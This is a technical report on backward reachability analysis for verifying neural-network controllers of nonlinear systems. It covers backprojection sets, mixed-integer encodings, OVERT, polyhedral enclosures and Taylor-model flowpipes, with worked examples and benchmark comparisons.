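# Backward reachability for neural-network controllers of nonlinear systems

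## Backprojection sets and what a nonlinear plant changes

A neural feedback loop is a physical system, called the plant, controlled by a neural network. The network takes the plant's state as input, such as a drone's position and velocity, and outputs a command. The command changes the state, and the cycle repeats. Researchers have trained such networks to walk legged robots over rough ground and to recover quadrotors from aggressive manoeuvres. The usual training procedures provide none of the safety guarantees that classical control design often can, so anyone who wants a guarantee has to prove it for the finished loop.

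Reachability analysis is one way to get such a proof. Forward reachability starts from the system's possible initial states and computes where the loop can take them. Backward reachability starts from a target, such as an obstacle or a goal, and computes which states the loop will take there. If the system starts outside the states that lead to an obstacle, it cannot hit that obstacle within the number of steps analyzed.

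The choice between forward and backward analysis matters when trajectories split. In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022) simulated a ground robot that starts to the left of an obstacle and passes above or below it, depending on where it starts. A forward analysis that describes each reachable set by one convex shape has to cover both branches and the gap between them, which contains the obstacle. That analysis took half a second and failed to certify a safe controller. The backward analysis took two seconds and succeeded, because the states that lead to the obstacle were all close to it and far from the starting region. Splitting the starting region in two might let the forward analysis succeed, but the split would have to follow the network's decision boundary exactly.

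### The loop and its sets

Time advances in steps. Write x(t) for the state at step t and u(t) for the control input. The plant is a function p that gives the next state, and the network is a function π that gives the control input, so the closed loop is

x(t+1) = p(x(t), π(x(t))).

The plant is linear if p(x, u) = Ax + Bu + c for known matrices A and B and a known vector c. The problem also includes the set U of control inputs that the hardware allows and the operating domain X, the set of states over which the analysis has to be valid.

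Let T be the target set. The backreachable set ignores the network and asks what any allowed input could do:

R₋₁(T) = { x in X : p(x, u) is in T for at least one u in U }.

The backprojection set asks what this particular network does:

P₋₁(T) = { x in X : p(x, π(x)) is in T }.

If the network respects the control limits, P₋₁(T) lies inside R₋₁(T). Repeating the operation gives the sets for more steps, so P₋₂(T) is the backprojection set of P₋₁(T), and P₋ₖ(T) contains the states that are in the target exactly k steps later. A proof of avoidance must therefore cover every k up to the horizon.

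A cart on a line shows how much backreachable and backprojection sets can differ. Let the plant be x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) with u between −1 and 1, and let the obstacle be the interval [−1, 1]. The backreachable set is [−2, 2], because from anywhere in that interval some allowed input takes the cart into the obstacle. Now let the controller push the cart away from the origin, with π(x) = x when x is between −1 and 1, and full force outward beyond that. (A network with two ReLU neurons computes this function exactly. A ReLU, the most common building block of such networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise.) Inside [−1, 1] the closed loop doubles x at each step, so the backprojection set is [−0.5, 0.5], the positions from which the cart is still in the obstacle one step later. For two steps, the backprojection set shrinks to [−0.25, 0.25], while the backreachable set grows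 to [−3, 3].

Here P₋₁ lies wholly inside the obstacle, so every later backprojection set does too, and the analysis can stop after one step. Rober, Katz and colleagues used this shortcut on a six-dimensional linearised quadrotor, where the first computed set fell inside the target.

The meaning of "backward reachable set" varies between papers. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) uses it for the states from which some allowed input leads to the target. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the backprojection set, the states that the network's own control carries to the target. The related-work survey in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) lists other definitions, so applying a result from one paper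 to another requires comparing their definitions first.

Exact backprojection sets are impractical to compute for realistic loops, so methods return an over-approximation or an under-approximation. An over-approximation contains every state that the loop takes into the target. If the target is an obstacle and the starting states lie outside the over-approximation at every step count checked, no trajectory hits the obstacle at those steps. An overlap is inconclusive, because the overlapping states may not reach the obstacle. An under-approximation contains only states that reach the target, so if the target is a goal and the under-approximation covers all the starting states, all of them reach the goal. Neither proof works with the other kind of set, because an under-approximation can omit a state that collides and an over-approximation can include a state that misses the goal. Rober, Everett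 and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, describe the difference as what the controller could do versus what it will certainly do. Rober, Katz and colleagues at one point describe over-approximations as a check that states are guaranteed to go to an obstacle, which looks like a slip for "could go".

For systems with disturbances such as wind, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues define two backprojection sets. The "may" set contains the states that can reach the target under at least one admissible disturbance, and the "must" set contains those that reach it under all of them. Proving avoidance requires an over-approximation of the "may" set, and proving arrival requires an under-approximation of the "must" set. Their backward condition for arrival is also stricter than the forward one, because the "must" set has to contain every starting state at a single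 step count, whereas the forward condition allows different starting states to arrive after different numbers of steps.

### Polytopes, linear programs and mixed-integer programs

Most of the methods describe sets by linear inequalities, each of which holds on one side of a flat boundary. A polytope is a bounded region defined by finitely many such inequalities. It is written { x : Hx ≤ h }, where each row of the matrix H and the matching entry of h give one inequality. Polytopes are convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of their points stays inside. A box is the simplest kind, with one interval for each coordinate.

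A linear program is the problem of maximising or minimising a linear expression under linear constraints. Solvers find the true optimum quickly, even with many variables. Minimising and maximising each coordinate over a set described by linear constraints gives the smallest box around that set. This takes two linear programs per coordinate, or twelve for a system with six states.

A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, adds variables that must be whole numbers, usually 0 or 1. Such a variable works as a switch between alternatives, so a MILP can describe shapes that no single polytope can. The ReLU function y = max(0, z) is the standard example. Suppose that z lies between a negative number lo and a positive number hi, and let b be 0 or 1. Then the four inequalities

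y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ hi·b,  y ≤ z − lo·(1 − b)

hold together only if y = max(0, z). Setting b = 1 forces y = z, and setting b = 0 forces y = 0. With one switch per neuron the program reproduces a whole ReLU network exactly. The price is the search over switch settings, of which n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ. Solvers rule out most of them without trying each one, but Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, still name the failure of MILP encodings to scale to large networks as a central obstacle in verifying these loops.

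### The easy case: a linear plant

Let the target be the polytope { y : Hy ≤ h } and let the plant be linear. A state and input lead to the target if H(Ax + Bu + c) ≤ h, which rearranges to

HAx + HBu ≤ h − Hc.

These inequalities are again linear, now in x and u together, so pulling the polytope back through the plant gives another region with flat sides. The calculation doesn't invert A, even though "running the plant backward" suggests solving for the old state. Fiacchini and Alamir (2017) point out in *Computing control invariant sets is easy* that the states that A sends into { Hx ≤ h } are { HAx ≤ h }, even if A is singular (has no inverse).

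A singular A can make the pulled-back region empty or unbounded. Fiacchini and Alamir give the example of a matrix that sets the first coordinate to 0 and keeps the second. A target whose first coordinate must lie between 1 and 2 then has no predecessors. If the target's first coordinate lies between −2 and 1 and its second between −2 and 2, the predecessors form an unbounded strip, since the first coordinate of the old state can be anything. The pulled-back region is sure to be a bounded polytope only once it is intersected with the operating domain.

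Computing the backreachable set itself still requires eliminating u from the inequalities, which is a geometric projection and is slow. *Scalable Zonotopic Under-approximation of Backward Reachable Sets for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2021) puts the typical limit of the exact approach at about four state dimensions. Listing corners instead of faces does not solve the problem, because a box in 20 dimensions has 40 faces and about a million corners. Computing a box with linear programs avoids both problems but loses some precision.

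Working backward does fail for the network. A ReLU sends every negative input to 0, so an output of 0 corresponds to an unbounded range of inputs, and these ranges multiply from layer to layer. Weight matrices are often singular or not square. As Fiacchini and Alamir remark, we can still write down the set of inputs that lead to a given output, but that set tends to be unbounded. For example, the cart's controller could have produced a control input of 1 from any position of 1 or beyond. Some researchers design networks to be invertible, but this rules out most of the controllers that people train. Pulling a set back through the network alone would not be enough anyway, because the plant receives the old state as well as the network's output.

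Running the network forward over a region that is sure to contain the backprojection set avoids this problem. For a linear plant, Rober, Everett and How first ignore the network and use the control limits to compute a box around the backreachable set, with two linear programs per coordinate. They then run CROWN, a tool for analysing networks in isolation, over that box. It returns two linear functions that enclose the network's output, Φx + β ≤ π(x) ≤ Ψx + α. Replacing a function by bounds of this sort is called relaxation. Finally, they replace the network with these bounds in the constraints, without relaxing the plant, and solve two more linear programs per coordinate to get a box around the backprojection set.

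For the cart, the backreachable set is [−2, 2], and over that interval the controller lies between the lines (2x − 1)/3 and (2x + 1)/3. The cart can reach the obstacle under *some* input between the lines if x is in [−0.8, 0.8], which over-approximates the true backprojection set, [−0.5, 0.5]. It reaches the obstacle under *every* such input if x is in [−0.4, 0.4], which under-approximates the true set. A cart that starts at 0.7 moves to 1.4, outside the obstacle, but the over-approximation includes 0.7 and so cannot certify that start as safe. All of this error comes from the two lines, which are valid only on [−2, 2]. At x = 3, the lower line gives 5/3, above the controller's actual output of 1.

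### What a nonlinear plant does to the picture

With a nonlinear plant, the same substitution gives H·p(x, u) ≤ h, and the inequalities are no longer linear. The region they describe can have curved edges and need not be convex or even in one piece.

The paper by Rober, Katz and colleagues includes a nonlinear version of the robot from the forking example. The controller picks a speed v and a heading θ, and the position moves by (v cos θ, v sin θ). If the speed can be anything from 0 to 1 and the target is a square, the backreachable set is a larger square with rounded corners, which no finite set of linear inequalities describes exactly. If instead the robot always moves at speed 1, like an aircraft that cannot hover, and the target is a small square 0.2 wide, the backreachable set is a ring, because a robot at the centre of the target cannot still be in the target one step later.

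Akinwande, Katz and colleagues mention ring-shaped and other irregular sets but call them uncommon in practice. Their judgement is about the systems people usually verify, but sets with rounded corners are fairly common.

Even with a linear plant, a ReLU network can make the backprojection set disconnected. The network divides the state space into polytopes and is linear on each of them, so the exact backprojection set is a union of polytopes that may lie apart. For example, with the cart's plant x + u, no limit on u, and the controller π(x) = 2·max(0, −x), the closed loop maps x to |x|, so a target around 1 has predecessors around both 1 and −1. A nonlinear plant adds curvature, as well as pieces and holes that exist even without the network.

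A nonlinear plant can cause difficulty even when it is easy to invert. The map x(t+1) = x(t)², for example, has the inverse ±√y. If the target is [0.81, 1.21], the states that reach it in one step are those in [−1.1, −0.9] and [0.9, 1.1], two intervals with a total length of 0.4. The smallest single box that contains both is [−1.1, 1.1], which has a length of 2.2, or 5.5 times that total. The calculation involves no network and no relaxation of the plant, so all of the excess comes from reporting the answer as one box. This report calls that excess box error.

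Box error can make a safety check fail unnecessarily. A system that starts at 0 stays there and never comes near the target, but the check would fail because 0 lies inside the box. Switching to a MILP does not fix this by itself. The program can represent both intervals internally, but minimising and maximising x gives only the endpoints −1.1 and 1.1, so the resulting box still includes the gap between the intervals. Splitting the domain at 0 and computing a box for each half recovers the two intervals exactly, as long as the boxes are kept separate.

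It is also easy to miss in reported accuracy. Rober, Katz and colleagues measure error as the excess area of the computed set relative to the tightest rectangle around the true backprojection set. On the squaring map, that measure gives an error of zero for [−1.1, 1.1]. For a linear double integrator (a mass whose acceleration is the control input), they report final-step errors between about 3 and 24.5 across three variants of the algorithm. These figures leave out any error the last rectangle adds, but they include box error from earlier steps, which carries over when the next step back starts from a box instead of the true set. Some error remained even when they divided the domain into a 100 by 100 grid, and they traced it to trajectories that pass through every computed box without passing through the true sets.

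Methods from two neighbouring fields avoid parts of the problem, but neither applies directly to a discrete-time loop with a neural network in it. In continuous time, a system with unique trajectories and no inputs can be run backward by reversing the sign of its dynamics, after which forward tools apply. A discrete-time map can't be reversed this way if it merges states, as squaring merges 1 and −1. For polynomial maps without a network, *Semidefinite Outer Approximation of the Backward Reachable Set* (2018) gives an optimisation method that produces a sequence of curved outer approximations of the preimage, whose excess shrinks to zero under certain assumptions.

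### Why the plant needs an operating domain

Backward analysis depends on the operating domain X because a target constrains where the system ends up but may leave its earlier states unbounded. If the target fixes only a vehicle's position, its predecessors include a vehicle a hundred metres away moving toward it at a hundred metres per step. Rober, Katz and colleagues fix X in advance for this reason, since the designer usually knows that such speeds do not occur. With a nonlinear plant, the set of predecessors can be unbounded even in one dimension. For x(t+1) = sin x(t), the predecessors of [0.5, 1] form an interval that repeats every 2π along the whole line.

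X must also contain every state that the system could occupy on the way to the obstacle, because a proof of avoidance covers only the states inside X. A generous X is safe but takes more computation. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, who start from the domain and do not assume control limits, find that their first over-approximation is very conservative because the domain can be far larger than the set of states that actually lead to the target.

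The domain also matters when the plant needs relaxing, because a linear bound on a curve may hold only over some region. For example, x² has no linear upper bound on the whole real line, because it eventually exceeds every line. On [−1.1, 1.1], the constant 1.21 is an upper bound, but it is loose near x = 0, where x² is small.

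## Bounding the plant with piecewise-linear functions

Two straight lines that join the points of the curve x² at x = −1.1, 0 and 1.1 give a tighter upper bound than the constant 1.21, and they are never more than about 0.30 too high. With four lines, the excess falls below 0.08. A function made of straight pieces is piecewise linear, and a MILP can represent it exactly by using binary variables to select the piece.

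Two methods extend this idea to plants with several variables. OVERT splits the plant into functions of one variable and bounds each of them. Polyhedral enclosures use a grid to bound a function of several variables as a whole.

### Rewriting the plant as one-variable curves

Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) designed OVERT for forward reachability. It outputs constraints that link the old state, the control input and the new state, and a solver can use them in either direction. Rober and colleagues therefore reuse OVERT to compute backprojection sets.

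OVERT handles each coordinate of the next state separately. It works through the formula for that coordinate and introduces a new variable for each intermediate result. For f = sin(x² + y − log z), with x, y and z all between 1 and 2, this gives

v₁ = x²,  v₂ = v₁ + y,  v₃ = log z,  v₄ = v₂ − v₃,  f = sin v₄.

The equations for v₂ and v₄ are linear and stay as they are. Each of the others contains one nonlinear function, and OVERT replaces the equation with a pair of inequalities such as L(x) ≤ v₁ ≤ U(x), where L and U are piecewise linear. Any values that satisfy the original equations also satisfy the inequalities, so the new constraints over-approximate the plant.

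OVERT needs a variable's range before it can bound a curve in that variable. Since v₁ lies between 1 and 4 and v₃ between 0 and 0.69, v₄ lies between 1.31 and 6, and the bounds on the sine must cover that whole range. The new variables stay in the final program, so x has the same value in every constraint that contains it. This keeps the bounds on a complicated formula fairly tight even though OVERT bounds its parts separately.

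### Bounding one curve

A curve is convex where it bends upward, as x² does everywhere, and concave where it bends downward. On a convex stretch, a chord (a straight line between two points on the curve) lies above the curve and a tangent lies below it. On a concave stretch, the reverse holds. OVERT first cuts the interval wherever the curve switches between convex and concave, then cuts each stretch into smaller pieces and draws a chord and a tangent for each piece.

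OVERT places the cuts to minimise the area between the bound and the curve. For chords, this leads to the condition

f′(xᵢ) = (f(xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₋₁)) / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁),

so the slope of the curve at each cut equals the slope of the line between the neighbouring cuts. For x² the condition gives evenly spaced cuts. For x³ on [0, 2] with a single cut, it puts the cut at about 1.155 instead of 1, because the curve bends more sharply toward 2. The excess area falls from 1 to about 0.92.

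The best tangent touches the curve at the midpoint of the piece. The area under a straight line equals its height at the midpoint times the width of the piece. At the midpoint, a tangent above a concave curve can't be lower than the curve, and it meets the curve there only if that is its point of tangency.

Sidrane and colleagues have not proved in general that their bounds are optimally tight, although they describe them that way. They derive the conditions that the best cuts must satisfy and report that the solutions they found appeared to be minima. They also force the bounds to meet the curve at both ends of each stretch so that neighbouring stretches join up, which makes the bounds somewhat looser.

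A badly placed cut makes the bound looser but still valid, because any chord of a convex curve lies above the curve. OVERT also moves every bound outward by a small amount to absorb rounding errors.

### How far a chord can be from its curve

Take a piece from a to b, of length h = b − a. At any x in the piece, the difference between the curve and its chord is

f(x) − chord(x) = ½ f″(z)(x − a)(x − b)

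for some point z in the piece. The product (x − a)(b − x) is largest at the midpoint, where it equals h²/4. If the second derivative is at most M in size on the piece, the error is therefore at most

M h²/8.

The gap between the chord and the midpoint tangent is also at most M h²/8. At a distance t from the midpoint, the tangent is at most M t²/2 from the curve and the chord is at most M(h²/4 − t²)/2 from it. These bounds add up to M h²/8 for every t. For x², where M = 2, the gap is exactly h²/4 across the whole piece.

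For x³ on [−2, 1.1], 10 evenly spaced breakpoints, including the two ends, form 9 pieces of length 3.1/9, or about 0.344. The second derivative, 6x, is largest in magnitude at −2, so M = 12 and the error is at most 12 × 0.344²/8, or about 0.18. The largest actual error is about 0.16, on the leftmost piece, where x³ runs from −8 to about −4.5. On the piece that contains 0, M is only about 1.7 and the error is at most 0.025. Even spacing uses more pieces than needed on the flat part of the curve, which is why OVERT optimises the positions of the breakpoints.

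The chords alone are not valid bounds for x³, because they run below the curve near −2 and above it near 1.1. Special ordered set approximations fix this by shifting all the chords up by 0.18 for the upper bound and down by 0.18 for the lower bound, but this makes the gap 0.36 everywhere. OVERT instead splits the domain at 0 and, on each part, uses chords on one side of the curve and tangents on the other.

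More breakpoints reduce the error but add binary variables. *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) uses the same breakpoints for the upper and lower bounds, so N breakpoints produce N − 1 polytopes and N − 1 binary variables. The trade-off for x³ on [−2, 1.1] is as follows.

| Breakpoints | Binary variables | Piece length | Chord error at most |
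|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1.03 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.344 | 0.18 |
| 19 | 18 | 0.172 | 0.044 |
| 37 | 36 | 0.086 | 0.011 |

Doubling the number of pieces doubles the number of binary variables and cuts the error limit to a quarter. If the same number of pieces has to cover an interval twice as wide, the limit is at least four times as large, so a wide operating domain makes the plant bounds much looser.

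### From bounds to a mixed-integer program

OVERT writes each piecewise-linear bound as a sum of "hat" functions, each multiplied by the bound's height at one breakpoint. The hat for a breakpoint is 1 there, falls linearly to 0 at the neighbouring breakpoints, and is 0 everywhere else. A hat needs only maximum and minimum operations, which a MILP can encode with binary switches much as it does a ReLU. For a pair of bounds, this takes roughly four times as many switches as the table lists, before the solver simplifies the program.

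The program then contains the plant bounds, the exact encoding of the network and the limits on the starting state. Minimising and maximising each coordinate of the next state gives a box. Solvers often stop with a small gap between the best solution found and the proven bound on the optimum. Sidrane and colleagues use the bound, so stopping early can only make the box larger.

The switches from the plant mattered less than those from the network. Sidrane and colleagues could add some pieces without making the program noticeably harder, and in all their experiments they used enough to keep the relative error of each bound under 2%. In one benchmark, a car model with two products in its dynamics and a 300-neuron controller took under 15 minutes. In another, a cart with a rotating mass inside it took more than 18 hours, although its dynamics contain only a single sine and its controller also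 had 300 neurons. The cart's horizon was longer (15 steps against 10), and its network had more layers and many more weights.

Sidrane and colleagues also compared OVERT with two other tools. On a pendulum over 25 steps, OVERT proved the safety property in 99 seconds. NNV, a reachability tool for neural networks, took 483 seconds, and its sets were too loose to prove the property. The team had to add discrete-time support to NNV, so its result may not reflect what a tool built for this setting could do. dReal, a general solver for nonlinear arithmetic, did not finish the pendulum problem within 12 hours.

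### What a product costs

The robot in the previous section moves by v·cos θ, the product of its speed and the cosine of its heading. No one-variable curve describes a product of two variables, so OVERT uses the identity

p·q = exp(log p + log q),

which holds only when p and q are positive. A cosine can be negative, so OVERT first shifts and rescales both factors to run from ξ to 1 + ξ, where ξ is a small positive constant.

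To see how this works, write c = cos θ and suppose that v ranges over [v₀, v₀ + V] and c over [c₀, c₀ + C]. Define

p = (v − v₀)/V + ξ and q = (c − c₀)/C + ξ.

With a = v₀ − ξV and b = c₀ − ξC, we have v = a + Vp and c = b + Cq, so

v·c = ab + aC·q + bV·p + VC·p·q.

Only the last term is nonlinear, and the identity turns it into two logarithms and an exponential.

The product therefore needs four curves: the cosine, the two logarithms and the exponential. With 10 breakpoints each, they require 36 binary variables, compared with 9 for the cosine alone. The car also needs v·sin θ for its other coordinate. Even if both products share the logarithm of the speed, they need seven curves in total.

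The rewriting also adds error. The second derivative of log p is −1/p², so with ξ = 0.1 its magnitude is 100 at the left end of the range and about 0.8 at the right end. Most of the breakpoints therefore have to be near the left end, and a smaller ξ makes this worse. Errors in the logarithms become multiplicative errors in the product. If the bounds on both logarithms are 0.05 too high, the product is too high by a factor of e^0.1, or about 10%, before the exponential adds its own error.

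### Polyhedral enclosures

*Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) avoids the logarithms. It bounds one-variable functions as OVERT does, but combines the results into bounds over a grid in several variables.

The construction starts with a finite set of points P and assigns a lower value L(p) and an upper value U(p) to each point p. It then divides the region into simplices (intervals in one dimension, triangles in two, tetrahedra in three) with corners in P. Every x in a simplex is a weighted average of the corners, with unique weights. Averaging the corners' lower values with the same weights gives the lower bound at x, and averaging their upper values gives the upper bound. The region between the two bounds over each simplex is a polytope, and the polyhedral enclosure is the union of these polytopes.

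The division into simplices must be a Delaunay triangulation, meaning that the sphere through the corners of any simplex has no point of P inside it. On a rectangular grid, this keeps each simplex within a single grid cell, but either diagonal of a rectangular cell satisfies the rule because all four corners lie on one circle. Akinwande and colleagues say that the values L and U enclose a function only if it lies between the bounds for every Delaunay triangulation of the grid.

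The product xy on the unit square shows how the choice of triangulation affects the bounds. Its values at the corners are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Cutting the square along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and interpolating gives min(x, y), which is 0.5 at the centre. The other diagonal gives max(0, x + y − 1), which is 0 at the centre. The true value there is 0.25, so the exact corner values give an upper bound with the first cut and a lower bound with the second. Raising the upper values at the corners by 0.25 and lowering the lower values by 0.25 encloses the product under either cut.

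To bound v·cos θ, the method bounds cos θ with piecewise-linear functions over a set of breakpoints and represents v exactly by its two end values. It then treats each factor as a function of both v and θ that is constant in one of them, and places both factors on the same grid, interpolating where a factor lacks a grid point. To add two functions, it adds their lower values and their upper values at each grid point. For a product such as v·cos θ, it finds the lowest and highest value of each factor in each grid cell, multiplies those ranges as intervals, and gives each grid point the loosest lower and upper bounds from the cells that touch it.

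Each step preserves the enclosure. Sums preserve it because the weighted average of a sum is the sum of the weighted averages. For products, the interval calculation contains every value that the product can take in the cell. Each corner's lower value is no higher than the lower end of that interval, so a weighted average of the lower values is no higher either. The same argument applies to the upper values. Interpolating at new grid points can produce simplices that follow the other diagonal of an old cell. The old bounds still hold there because they are required to hold for every triangulation. Division works like multiplication, provided that the enclosure of the denominator does not contain 0.

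The interval step gives loose bounds. On the square [1, 2] × [1, 2], it bounds xy between the constants 1 and 4, a gap of 3. The McCormick envelope, a standard set of four linear bounds on a product over a box, has a gap of at most 0.5 there. Halving a cell's sides cuts the McCormick gap to a quarter but the interval gap only to about half. Akinwande and colleagues therefore use McCormick bounds for products where they can. In a five-step test on the car model, this reduced the final set's volume by 56% and increased the computation time from 19.8 to 23.8 seconds.

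### How the enclosures compare with OVERT in size

In the MILP, each grid point gets a non-negative weight, and the weights sum to 1. Each simplex gets a binary variable, and only the corners of the selected simplex can have nonzero weights. The state is the weighted average of the grid points, and the function's output must lie between the weighted averages of the lower and upper bounds at those points.

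For v·cos θ with 10 breakpoints for the angle and 2 for the speed, the grid has 9 cells and 18 triangles, so it needs 18 binary variables, compared with 36 for the rewritten product. The two enclosures aren't equally accurate, but the counts show that the triangulated one can be smaller when a function has few variables.

This advantage disappears as the number of variables grows. A grid over three variables with 10 breakpoints each has 729 cells and can have up to 4,374 simplices, at six per cell. The number of binary variables in OVERT depends on how many curves the formula contains, so a three-variable formula with five curves needs 45 at the same resolution.

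Akinwande and colleagues reduce the number of binary variables by giving each simplex a binary code, so that 4,374 simplices need only 13 binary variables. Each simplex then needs its own weights, which raises the number of continuous variables from 1,000 to 17,496. This encoding cut the solving time from 520 to 354 seconds on the cart benchmark and from 1,949 to 1,634 seconds on the car. These modest gains suggest that the number of binary variables isn't the main factor in solving time.

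### The measured comparison

Akinwande and colleagues built the enclosures into a tool called OvertPoly and compared it with OVERTVerify, the solver that goes with OVERT. They compared the tools only on forward reachability, using benchmarks from an annual competition for verification tools. The reported volumes are those of the final computed set.

| Benchmark | State variables | OvertPoly time | OVERTVerify time | Extra volume with OvertPoly |
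|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1.1 s | 0.7 s | 0.5% |
| Cruise control | 6 | 12.3 s | 110.9 s | 1.5% |
| Cart with rotating mass | 4 | 562 s | 984 s | 3.5% |
| Car | 4 | 3,941 s | 16,348 s | 59% |

OVERTVerify produced the tighter set every time. The difference is small except on the car, the only one of the four systems whose dynamics multiply two different state variables. There, OvertPoly's four-dimensional set has 59% more volume, which makes it about 12% wider per coordinate on average and could still decide whether a proof succeeds. Akinwande and colleagues conclude that OvertPoly improves on existing tools in both time and precision, but the gain in precision holds only against CORA, which propagates sets through the plant and network without solving MILPs. CORA was faster on the pendulum and cruise control, but its sets were far larger and it failed to verify the other two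 systems.

OvertPoly is faster partly because of the enclosures and partly because it leaves out of each program the parts of the plant that don't affect the coordinate in question. In the cruise-control system, each coordinate depends on only two or three of the six state variables. Without this shortcut, OvertPoly took 186 seconds on that benchmark, longer than OVERTVerify. The published results don't include a version of OVERTVerify with the same shortcut, so they don't show how much each contributes.

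Results with other networks support the same conclusion. When Akinwande and colleagues trained new controllers for the cart, both tools finished in two to three seconds, which suggests that the original network accounted for most of the solving time. For the car, they trained controllers with 250, 500 and 1,000 neurons. OvertPoly was four to seven times faster, and its sets were 29% to 134% larger.

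The hardest test was a simplified aircraft with six state variables, three for its orientation and three for its rotation, whose dynamics contain products of several variables. Akinwande and colleagues analysed up to 20 steps in a single program, without reducing the set to a box between steps. OVERTVerify took more than three hours at three steps, while OvertPoly took less than three hours even at 20. By then, however, OvertPoly's sets were several orders of magnitude larger in volume than OVERTVerify's.

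Later work still uses the enclosures despite their looseness. *The FABRIC Strategy*, by Akinwande and colleagues, uses them in a backward algorithm that also shrinks the region over which the plant needs bounds. *Closing the Loop*, also by Akinwande and colleagues, describes them as the basis of the leading combinatorial solvers for nonlinear neural feedback loops.

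## Taylor models and plants in continuous time

OVERT and polyhedral enclosures both start from a formula for the next state, which they split into one-variable curves. Models of physical systems are usually differential equations, dx/dt = f(x, u), and the next state is the solution after one control period. This solution rarely has a formula, but Taylor models can still bound it.

### A polynomial plus an interval

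A Taylor model of a function g over a region D consists of a polynomial q and an interval I such that g(x) lies in q(x) + I for every x in D. The interval, called the remainder, bounds the polynomial's error.

The Taylor series of sin x around 0 is x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − …, and the error from cutting it off is at most the size of the first omitted term. Stopping after x³/6 therefore leaves an error of at most |x|⁵/120, which is below 0.00027 on [−0.5, 0.5]. On that range, x − x³/6 with the remainder interval [−0.00027, 0.00027] is a Taylor model of order 3. The remainder depends on the order and the width of the range of x as follows, with each entry rounded up.

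| Interval | Order 1 | Order 3 | Order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 0.5] | ±0.021 | ±0.00027 | ±0.0000016 |
| [−1, 1] | ±0.17 | ±0.0084 | ±0.0002 |
| [−2, 2] | ±1.34 | ±0.27 | ±0.026 |
| [−4, 4] | ±10.7 | ±8.6 | ±3.3 |

Doubling the width of the region multiplies the Taylor remainder by 8 at order 1, by 32 at order 3 and by 128 at order 5, but multiplies the error of a chord by only 4. Taylor models therefore improve faster than chords as the region shrinks and worsen faster as it grows. On [−4, 4], even the order-5 model is worse than the constant bounds −1 and 1.

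The polynomial also keeps track of how a result depends on the variables. For x − sin x on [−0.5, 0.5], plain interval arithmetic subtracts one range from the other and gets [−0.98, 0.98]. With the Taylor model, the two x terms cancel, leaving x³/6 plus the remainder, a sum of at most about 0.021 in absolute value.

To multiply two Taylor models, we multiply the polynomials, then move any terms above the chosen order into the remainder, along with the products that involve either interval. For the robot's v·cos θ, with v between 0 and 1 and θ between −0.5 and 0.5, the result is v − vθ²/2 + [0, 0.0027]. OVERT needed four curves for this product. But a linear or mixed-integer program can't use the Taylor model's vθ² term directly because it isn't linear. Cutting the model back to order 2 moves that term into the remainder, which widens to [−0.125, 0.0027].

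### Solving the plant's equation forward

A digital controller samples the state, computes an input and holds it until the next sample. Let Δ be the time between samples and F(x, u, t) the state the plant reaches from x after time t with the input held at u. The one-step plant map is p(x, u) = F(x, u, Δ).

For example, let dx/dt = u·x, where the controller sets the growth rate u between −1 and 1, and let Δ = 0.2. The exact solution is F(x, u, t) = x·eᵘᵗ, so we can check the bounds against it.

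Taylor-model tools don't need the exact solution. They rewrite the differential equation as

F(x, u, t) = x + ∫₀ᵗ f(F(x, u, s), u) ds

and put a guess for F into the right-hand side, which returns a better guess. This is called Picard iteration. In the example, the guess x becomes x + uxt, and then x + uxt + u²xt²/2.

To find the remainder, the tool guesses an interval ±e, adds it to the polynomial, substitutes the sum into the integral, and checks that the resulting remainder stays within the guess. If x is at most 1.5, the integral returns a remainder of at most ±(0.002 + 0.2e). A guess of 0.002 fails because the integral returns 0.0024, but a guess of 0.003 works because it returns 0.0026. A set of candidate solutions that the integral maps into itself must contain the true solution, so 0.0026 is a proven error bound. The largest actual error is about 0.0021.

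Repeating this over short time steps gives a chain of Taylor models, called a flowpipe, that contains every trajectory. Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan built Flow* to compute flowpipes for plants without networks. *ReachNN* (2019) combined Taylor-model flowpipes with a polynomial bound on the network, although Rober and colleagues still wrote in 2022 that Flow* and similar tools could not analyse neural feedback loops.

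Its successors also bound the network's output over the current set of states at each sample, then compute a flowpipe to the next sample. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) passes Taylor models through the network layer by layer, so the control input remains a function of the initial state rather than just a range. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) adds the input to the state with the equation du/dt = 0, which holds it constant. This technique is also useful for backward reachability.

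Remainders build up over long horizons. When Shen and Chou extended their quadrotor analysis to five times its original length, the median computed set had 18.6 times the volume of a set estimated by simulation. This median excludes the 42% of runs in which the computed set became infinitely large. Splitting the initial set reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of failed runs to 24%.

### Running the plant backward

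While the input is fixed, we can reverse the sign as in the first section and solve dx/dt = −f(x, u). In the example, a state y at the end of the period came from y·e^(−uΔ) at the start.

*Under-approximate Flowpipes for Non-linear Continuous Systems* (Chen, Sankaranarayanan and Ábrahám, 2014) derives a Taylor model of the reverse flow from the forward one with little computation. It replaces t with −t in the polynomial and bounds the remainder using the standard formula for a Taylor series' error, which contains the next derivative of the solution and a power of t. A bound on that derivative over the forward flowpipe also holds for the reverse flow, because both pass through the same states, and only the remainder's sign can change. Computing a second flowpipe backward from the end of the first would take longer and would carry over the first one's over-approximation.

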